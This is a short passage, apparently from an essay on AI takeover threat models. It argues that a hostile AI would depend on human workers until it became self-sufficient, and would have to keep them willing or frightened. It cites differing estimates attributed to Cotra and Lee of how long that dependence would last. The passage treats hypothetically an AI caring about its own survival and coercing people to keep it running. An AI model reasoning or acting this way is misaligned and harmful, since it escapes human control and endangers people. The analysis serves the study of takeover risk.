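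An AI that only wanted to destroy would never need anyone's loyalty. Before it became self-sufficient, though, it would risk destroying the people who kept it running, which would restrain it only if it cared about surviving.

The evidence from these wars will therefore probably become less relevant as machines take over more of the work. Cotra estimates that AI could need no human workers within ten years. On Lee's estimate, an AI would probably depend on human workers for several decades, and would have to keep enough of them willing, or frightened enough, to go to work.
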